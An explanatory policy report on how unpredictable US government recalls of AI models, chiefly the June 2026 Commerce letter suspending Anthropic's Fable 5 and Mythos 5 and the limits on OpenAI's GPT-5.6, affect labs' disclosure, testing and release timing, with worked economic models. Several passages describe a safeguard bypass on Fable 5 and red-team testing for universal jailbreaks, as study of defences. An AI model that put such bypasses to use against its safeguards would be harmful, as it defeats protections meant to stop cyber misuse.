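# How unpredictable government intervention after release affects AI labs' disclosure and safety incentives

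## What is post-release intervention, and when is it unpredictable?

Post-release intervention is government action that restricts, changes or withdraws an AI model after its developer has begun offering it to users. In the United States, it was largely hypothetical until June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic. The company responded by switching off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never before used export controls to govern access to an AI model.

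Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, among the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now have to plan for the chance that the government will take a model off the market for reasons they learn only afterwards. Their plans matter to everyone else because the labs hold most of the information about what their models can do. Fear of a recall might lead them to share less of that information, but it might also lead them to build stronger safeguards.

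### How a frontier model reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six overlapping stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and then monitoring and updating it. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Post-training refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the lab spends much of that before the first customer pays anything. Economists call this spending irreversible to the extent that the lab cannot recover it if someone stops the release.

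Before release, the lab runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems. It also hires people to attack the safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one makes the model respond as if it had none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short initial session. Anthropic also added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. It set these cautiously, knowing they would also catch some harmless requests.

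Labs often release a model to a small group first and to everyone later. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model to selected cyber defenders. In June, it released a later model of the same class, Fable 5, for general use. Only the smaller group got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

All of these are hosted models, which run on servers that the lab or a cloud company controls. Users send in requests and get answers back without holding the weights, so the lab can change the product for everyone at once, at any time. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the options: block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. A government that can give orders to the lab can make it use any of these controls.

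Developers have no such control over published weights, because anyone can download them and run a private copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. As Bengio and colleagues point out, websites that host the files can hinder casual users by deleting them, but people who already have copies keep them. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. But nobody can recall the model itself, which appeals to some buyers. Lawfare reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control".

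### The forms intervention takes

Four forms have come up in the United States, three of them in the dispute over Fable 5.

- A recall is an order or request that takes a released model off the market, for a time or for good. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.
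- An export-control letter requires a company to get a licence before it gives foreigners access to a technology. Commerce used one on June 12, and Anthropic, unable to check users' nationality in real time, shut everyone out.
- A request to limit a launch keeps a new model to a small group at first. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to do this with GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
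- A demand to change safeguards leaves the model in place on condition that the lab repairs it. The "fix" half of the request to Anthropic was one, and the company later trained a classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases.

These forms of intervention overlap. The June 12 letter legally imposed a licence requirement, but its effect was a recall, which is what Anthropic called it. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on its power to send an "is informed" letter, which binds a single company immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. He also doubts that remote use of a hosted model counts as an export. The request to OpenAI came before release, so it falls outside the strict definition of post-release intervention. It is still relevant because a lab deciding how to behave has to consider the same government in both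 cases.

### What a lab may be unable to foresee

Intervention is hard to predict when labs don't know how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that developers have no agreed standard for which findings are most urgent, and governments have none for when to step in. Knowing the model's capabilities would not have helped much. The report behind the June letter included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cyber skills. Anthropic is an interested party, and Sacks described the same jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. But if the two sides could not agree on how serious the finding was after examining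 it, a lab could hardly have worked out the threshold for intervention beforehand.

The timing of an intervention can also be unpredictable. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the launch, and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government on testing the safeguards in the weeks before, so it might reasonably have thought the time for objections had passed. Timing also affects what a recall disrupts, from the launch itself in the first week to the products customers have built on the model a year later.

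Intervention can also be unpredictable in its procedure, meaning who decides, on what evidence, and under which law. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new models, and ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two of them. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the same events as de facto government approval. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in August and kept the text private. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. Labs also could not be sure which office to talk to.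 According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Commerce, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director were all involved in June, and the last two were in conflict.

Finally, a lab may not know how severe the remedy will be or how long it will last. The Commerce letter covered only foreign nationals, but in practice the restriction was total. The letter contained no specific details of the government's concern, so Anthropic could not at first say how long a repair would take. Fable 5 came back after nineteen days, but a lab planning its next launch has no good reason to treat that as typical.

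A government can settle any one of these and leave the others open. For example, it could publish an exact trigger and still let an official choose between a warning and a shutdown.

### Strictness and unpredictability

Labs complain that their losses from intervention are too large and that nobody can predict those losses. These two complaints are easy to confuse. Here, strictness means the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Unpredictability means how widely the possible government responses to the same release vary.

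Suppose a release will earn a lab $50 million if the government leaves it alone. One government always imposes a duty that costs the lab $30 million. Another withdraws the model 30% of the time, at a cost of $100 million, and otherwise does nothing. The expected loss is $30 million in both cases, because 0.3 × 100 = 30, but only the second loss varies. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is about $46 million. This comes from the formula *L* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a chance *p* of losing an amount *L*, which here gives 100 × √0.21.

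| Policy | Possible losses | Expected loss | Standard deviation | What the lab ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain cost | 30 always | 30 | 0 | +20 |
| Occasional recall | 0 (70%) or 100 (30%) | 30 | about 46 | +50 or −50 |
| Rare, ruinous recall | 0 (97%) or 1,000 (3%) | 30 | about 171 | +50 or −950 |
| Higher certain cost | 40 always | 40 | 0 | +10 |

The top three policies are equally strict and differ only in unpredictability. The bottom one is stricter than any of them and perfectly predictable.

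A lab that cared only about its average profit, and had to make a single, final decision, would treat the top three alike. The spread of outcomes can change a lab's decision if the lab could not survive the bad outcome, or if its investors would demand a higher return for bearing the risk. It can also matter if the lab is able to hold the model back and see how the government treats a rival, because waiting then has value. Watching a rival is even more useful when a lab does not know the odds, as real labs do not. A lab that thinks the chance of a recall is equally likely to be 5% or 55% faces the same 30% chance on its next release as a lab that knows the chance is 30%, but it can learn a good deal about the true chance from a rival's release.

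The spread is also easy to confuse with the lab's ability to change its own odds. Suppose a recall would cost the lab 100, and spending 10 on safeguards cuts the chance of a recall from 30% to 10%. The lab's expected recall cost falls by 20, so it should spend the money. It would have the same incentive if the spending cut a certain cost from 30 to 10, so the incentive doesn't come from unpredictability.

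There is fair evidence from outside AI that the distinction matters. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, define regulatory uncertainty as a lack of clarity over what the rules are or how officials will apply them. They find mixed results for the effect of regulation on innovation, but much more consistent results for the effect of uncertainty. They also note that firms may cut long-term investment even when the immediate burden is fairly light. However, their evidence is about how much firms invest and invent, so we can infer little from it about how candidly firms report dangers or how carefully they test.

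The events of June 2026 alone are not enough to separate the effects of strictness and unpredictability. According to a Cato Institute (2026) commentary written the day after the letter, the prospect of such restrictions had not been influencing the labs' decisions. If that is right, strictness and unpredictability rose together, from about zero to roughly the levels in the second row of the table, so a lab that behaved differently afterwards could have been reacting to either.

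### Before or after release, by rule or by discretion

Governments can intervene before or after a model's release, and in either case they can act on a threshold rule or on discretion. A threshold rule is a published test, such as the amount of computing used in training, that determines in advance which duties apply. Discretion is an official's power to decide case by case without such a test.

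| | By rule | By discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A law requires certain safety steps for every model above a published level of training compute | The White House asks OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 |
| After release | A regulation suspends any model with a confirmed universal jailbreak until a repair passes a published test (hypothetical) | Commerce sends Anthropic the June 12 letter |

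The hypothetical case is plausible. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. A government could attach its own consequences to the scores, such as taking no action below one score, giving the lab three days to repair the model above it, and suspending the model immediately at the top of the scale. A recall under that rule would still come after release, and it could be as drastic as the one in June.

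Under such a rule, a lab would still be unsure whether its model will be recalled. Anthropic, for example, expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. If three models in ten turn out to have a disqualifying flaw, always recalling them produces the same average loss and spread of losses as in the second row of the earlier table. But the lab's uncertainty would be about its own model, which it can test, rather than about what officials will do with a given finding. Unpredictability here therefore refers to the range of responses to the same release.

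A government can also be unpredictable when it acts before release. OpenAI changed its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it does so through a transparent process set in statute. At least these two companies object mostly to the government's discretion.

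### Four ways a lab might respond

A lab that fears an intervention it cannot foresee might publish less about its models' dangerous abilities or tell officials less. It might test less, since results it never produced can't be used against it. It might change where or whether it releases models, by launching abroad first, skipping some countries or keeping its best models for its own use. Or it might invest more in safety, so that there are fewer problems to find. It could also delay release while doing any of these, and it could easily combine them, for example by building better safeguards while saying less about why it needed them.

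A lab's best response depends largely on what triggers intervention. It has reason to hide information and test less if the government reacts to what it hears, and to invest in safety if the government reacts to what the model can actually be made to do. A lab that cannot tell which trigger applies has some reason to do both, so theory alone will not settle how unpredictable intervention affects its behavior.

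If a lab spends more on safety after June 2026, some of that increase might have happened even without a recall. Anthropic says that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, when no recall had yet occurred.

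## What happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026?

### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before Anthropic's models went offline, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created a voluntary route for labs to work with the government. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got them.

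The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing gives labs limited protection. It restricts only how officials may read section 3, which covers the benchmarks and the framework. Section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers and prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. So Commerce probably didn't violate the disclaimer's terms when it used its export-control powers on June 12, although it did go against the disclaimer's spirit.

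Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 53 days before the framework was due, so it had no agreed process to follow and dealt with officials informally. Two accounts of those dealings come from people on Anthropic's side. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Someone close to the company made a stronger claim to Reuters, that the government had approved the deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by iTnews).

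### From launch to shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials to share its researchers' report on a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial stake in the model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" they did not explain. The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

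Later accounts often compress these events. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for documents about the government's AI policy, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the directive led to a worldwide suspension within 90 minutes. In Axios' timeline, the 90 minutes were an informal deadline that had passed before the letter came. By Anthropic's account, a little over four hours passed between the first demand and the legal order, while the government says the company had longer and refused throughout that time.

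### The legal instrument

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance (Bloomberg, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The restriction included "deemed exports", in which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (law firm Steptoe, *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*).

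The ban on foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality on a Friday evening. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule depended on nationality, not location. Anthropic would have had to distinguish an American in Ohio from a Canadian in Ohio, on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and lock out its own foreign employees. The other way to stay online was to obtain licences covering all the foreign users, which the Commerce Department decides whether to grant.

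Commerce issues "is informed" letters like this one under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. It has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters are private, and a public rule often follows. The June letter was broader than these, applying to every foreign national and to products that had previously been under no export controls.

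Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They understood him to have used section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses. That fits with Lutnick's own letter, a copy of which Reuters saw, in which he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Most likely, he stated the legal finding that the regulation requires without giving the facts behind it.

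The four members asked twelve questions, including whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the controls, and whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act sets for "emerging" technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the dispute ended without a court reviewing these issues.

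### How serious was the flaw?

According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration the company saw on June 12 revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

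Officials thought Anthropic refused to take a warning seriously. David Sacks said the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix or withdraw the model. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

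Anthropic and the administration seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic compared what the bypass produced with what other models produce, and found no difference. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That suggests officials cared mainly about how powerful the model behind the safeguards was. On this view, even a harmless bypass is worrying if it makes a harmful one more likely. Officials could therefore be right to treat the bypass as a warning even if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing new.

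How strong a warning this was depends on how well the safeguards held up otherwise, and the public evidence on that favours Anthropic. CAISI researchers tested the original and repaired safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government because Kessler named CAISI when members asked who had assessed the risk. However, this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published the assessment it relied on in June.

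There is less disagreement about whether Anthropic refused to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and it probably did. Politico also reported that Amodei resisted requests to do so, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It is still unclear whether refusing was reasonable, given that Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no explanation.

### The suspicion of a political motive

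Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Just Security reported, but did not endorse, speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out the company's models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress groups the export controls with other cases in which the administration targeted its opponents, but concedes that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

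The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial, and there is also evidence against one. The alarm came from one of Anthropic's own investors. Two weeks later the administration restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. But bad relations may still have made officials quicker to escalate, and they seem to have affected the negotiations. Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

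### How the controls came off

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove counted more than 100 of them, made up of US companies and federal agencies. Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's own programme. The letter did not unblock Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, which stayed unavailable to everyone for the next few days. Protect Democracy points out that the government has published neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them.

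Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are secret. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". It set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

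### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Mythos 5 was partially cleared. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three versions, OpenAI says it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. At their request, it started with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Journalists described a stronger government role. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies in the group. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance first. According to a second-hand account in Techopedia, Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without approval.

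Reports of the request mention general cybersecurity risks but no specific jailbreak like the one Amazon found, so the model's capabilities alone seem to have been enough to prompt it. OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on one benchmark of exploiting software flaws, and used about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol did not independently produce a complete working attack, and OpenAI judged that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for cyber danger in the company's own safety framework. All this is consistent with what an official had told Axios on June 13, that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

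The White House cleared the general launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to Axios, as cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI set the launch for July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A week later, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were also deciding who would get early access to future models, a choice the labs had previously made themselves. A White House official again denied giving approvals. But when a member asked at the July hearing what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

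### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary framework was complete, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. More companies saw the framework at a White House meeting the next day, and people briefed on that meeting described it for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. It covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release instead of early versions.

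The framework excludes open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports this exemption. The framework's text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release, so two models with equal cyber abilities can get different treatment depending on whether the developer publishes the weights.

The benchmarks and the framework are secret for different reasons. Under the executive order, the benchmarking process is classified, and officials share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Axios reported that the threshold for coverage is classified too. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has chosen not to publish it. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that officials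 might have to withhold some parts but called on them to publish the standards and requirements.

Protect Democracy had by then sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November the administration declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal appears to stand as of December 2026.

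Publishing the framework would help labs plan their launches, but they might learn little from it about recalls. People who have seen the framework say it governs review before release. The classified threshold determines which models the government reviews, and a lab could pass that review and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received three days after launch.

### Scoring the episode

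The table rates each case on the four sources of unpredictability. The ratings are judgements based on public accounts. The last column describes a lab planning a closed model at the level of Mythos.

| Source | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | A new model in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High: no published standard, and the two sides disagreed about the flaw's severity | Medium: the model was near the Mythos level, which an official had named as the bar | Medium for review before release, high for recall |
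| Timing | High: three days after launch, with hours of warning | Medium: before general release, but it upset a planned launch | Low for review if the 30-day limit holds, high for recall |
| Procedure | High: a novel use of export controls with no interagency review | High: an informal request with no stated legal basis | Medium for labs that have seen the framework, high for the rest |
| Remedy | High: a total shutdown with no end date | Medium: a small preview that OpenAI expected to last weeks | High: Commerce can reimpose controls without stated criteria |

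Government intervention therefore became somewhat more predictable after June, mostly for the few labs that helped with the draft and mostly in the period before a model's release. Smaller developers gained less, though Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

### What a rival lab could learn

Rival labs could learn from the public record that the government is willing to shut down a hosted model within a day of hearing about a flaw, and that it has a legal instrument that works that fast. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government beforehand, but this did not prevent the order. Staying silent would not have protected Anthropic either, because officials heard about the flaw from Amazon. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic had made a repair and some promises.

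It is much harder to tell which fact about Anthropic's case was decisive. Suppose that a rival on good terms with the administration starts with three explanations and thinks them equally likely:

- The government issues an order whenever someone bypasses the safeguards on a Mythos-level model.
- It does so only if the lab also refuses to fix or pause the model.
- It does so only if the lab is out of favour.

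All three explanations predict what happened on June 12, so the rival still gives each a probability of one in three. GPT-5.6 adds some evidence. Suppose the rival thinks the government would have limited OpenAI's launch of that model with 80% probability under either of the first two explanations, and with 20% probability under the third, political one. By Bayes' rule, each of the first two rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2), or about 44%, and the political explanation falls to about 11%.

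If someone now bypasses the rival's safeguards, the rival's chance of receiving an order is about 89% if it refuses to act and 44% if it cooperates. These invented numbers illustrate why the GPT-5.6 case could weaken the political explanation without helping to choose between the other two. OpenAI had no publicly reported jailbreak to fix, and it did as the government asked. To separate those two explanations, a rival would need to see what happens to a lab that has a serious jailbreak and cooperates immediately.

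Until then, a rival has good reason to agree quickly to officials' requests, even if that means pausing a product over a flaw it considers trivial. One person familiar with the events predicted this the day after the shutdown, telling Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later fits that prediction, although it might have accepted a short preview anyway.

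## Does the risk of a recall delay releases?

A lab with a finished model can release it now or wait to see what the government does. Waiting costs sales, but it can save the lab from paying for a launch that the government then undoes. Economists have modelled this kind of choice for decades, usually for investments such as factories and oil fields. Their models imply that the risk of a recall delays a release only if the lab can learn something useful by waiting and its rivals leave it time to do so. There is little direct evidence from AI. The clearest delay since June 2026, OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, came at the government's request, so it is weak evidence of what labs would choose by themselves.

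### The option to wait

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later, when more is known. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with a widget factory that costs $800 to build and then makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

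If the firm builds today, it can expect revenue worth $1,100 in today's money, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. A 50% chance of $850 in a year is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year of sales and the usual rule is to go ahead with any project that has a positive expected profit.

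This result holds only if the cost is irreversible and the firm can wait. A firm that could get its $800 back would have no reason to hesitate, and one that had to choose now or never should build now. The firm doesn't have to dislike risk, since all these figures are plain averages. So unpredictable policy can change the behaviour of a lab that cares only about its average profit, as long as the lab can put off its decision. Pindyck concludes that stable, credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do.

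The irreversible costs that matter to an AI lab depend on the decision it is making. By the time a model is ready, the lab has already spent the money to train it, so that money should not affect the release. The relevant costs are then those of launching, such as marketing, customer support and computing capacity. Some of these are recoverable, because chips set aside for one model can run another. The lab makes its largest irreversible commitment earlier, when it decides whether to train the model, so the fear of a recall could affect that decision more than the release date.

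### How uncertainty raises the bar

In the widget example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. Most projects are not like that, and their value keeps moving. McDonald and Siegel solved this harder problem in 1986, and economists often call the answer the Dixit–Pindyck threshold, after a later textbook. Let *V* be the present value of what the project will earn and *I* its irreversible cost. The firm should invest once *V* reaches

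*V\** = *I* × *b* / (*b* − 1)

where

*b* = 1/2 − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √( [(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − 1/2]² + 2*r*/*σ*² ).

Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in *V*. The payout rate, *δ*, is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up each year it waits, which for a block of flats would be the rent.

The formula comes from two conditions at the threshold. First, the option must be worth what the firm gets by investing, *V\** − *I*. Second, the two values must rise at the same rate as *V* increases, or the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Below the threshold, the option is worth *a* × *V^b*, where *a* is a constant, so the second condition makes it worth *V\**/*b* at the threshold. Setting this equal to *V\** − *I* and rearranging gives the formula.

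If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%, the formula for *b* simplifies to 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/*σ*²). With a volatility of 0.2, *b* is 2 and the threshold is 2*I*, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With a volatility of 0.4, *b* is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7*I*. A project costing $60 million would have to be worth $120 million at the lower volatility and about $224 million at the higher one.

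These thresholds are probably far too high for a frontier model, because a lab that waits loses much more than 4% of the model's value a year. If each quarter of delay removes a fifth of that value, the payout rate is about 89% a year. The thresholds then fall to 1.02*I* and 1.09*I*, so doubling the volatility hardly matters, and the lab should release almost as soon as the model's value covers the cost of launching it.

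Another reason to be careful with the formula is that it assumes *V* moves in many small random steps, roughly as a share price does. A recall is a single large loss that may or may not happen, so a simpler model describes it better.

### A release under threat of recall

Suppose launching a model costs a lab 60. The model earns 100, or 20 if the government recalls it, which happens with probability *p*. The lab can also wait three months to launch, which cuts revenue by a fifth, to 80 without a recall or 16 with one.

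Releasing now earns the lab 40 − 80*p* on average. If waiting a quarter reveals the government's position, the lab launches only when it knows the model is safe from recall. It then earns 80 − 60 = 20, so waiting is worth 20 × (1 − *p*) on average. Waiting earns more than releasing now whenever *p* is above 1/3.

But the government may show its position only by reacting to a release. A lab that waits then learns nothing before it launches and loses a fifth of its revenue. It earns 20 − 64*p* on average, which is less than it would earn by releasing now, whatever the value of *p*. If *p* is above 1/2, releasing now also loses money on average, and the lab should cancel the launch. In this case, the risk of a recall can therefore give a lab reason to cancel a release but not to postpone it.

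The lab's third option is to spend 3 on a pilot, a limited release to a few users that reveals the government's position during the same quarter. If that position is favorable, the lab launches fully and makes 20. The pilot plan is worth 17 − 20*p*, which beats an immediate full launch when *p* is above about 0.38.

| Plan | Average profit | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
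| Release now | 40 − 80*p* | 24 | 8 | −8 |
| Wait, and learn the government's position | 20 − 20*p* | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 20 − 64*p* | 7.2 | −5.6 | −18.4 |
| Pilot, then release if the answer is good | 17 − 20*p* | 13 | 9 | 5 |

The example also separates the effect of unpredictability from that of strictness. At *p* = 0.4, the expected loss from a recall is 32. If the government instead charged the lab a fixed 32 for every release, the lab would still make 8 by releasing now. It would lose money by waiting, because it would pay the same charge out of lower revenue, so it would release immediately. The two policies are equally strict for a lab that releases now, but only the unpredictable one gives it a reason to wait.

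Waiting helps only if a recall is severe enough to turn the launch into a loss. If a recalled model still earned 70, the launch would make money even after a recall, and the lab should go ahead whatever the value of *p*. A nineteen-day interruption like Fable 5's might well be this mild, unless many customers leave for good. If it is, labs that delay are worrying about a longer recall than Fable 5's.

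### Watching a rival

In December 2026, a lab that waited to release a model might learn a little if the White House published its framework or a court ruled on the Commerce Department's use of export controls, but neither looks close. The government has mostly revealed its position by reacting to particular models, so the case in which a lab can learn only by releasing seems closer to reality.

A lab can also let a rival release first and watch what happens, as makers of medical devices sometimes do. This gives it the benefit of a pilot without the expense of running one. But the rival may wait too. Take two identical labs at *p* = 0.4, each with a single chance to hold back. A lab expects 8 if it releases now and 12 if it waits while the other releases, so each wants the other to go first. If both wait, neither learns anything, and both get nothing because a later launch would lose money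 on average. If they cannot coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to release with a probability of two-thirds, which leaves a one-in-nine chance that nobody releases.

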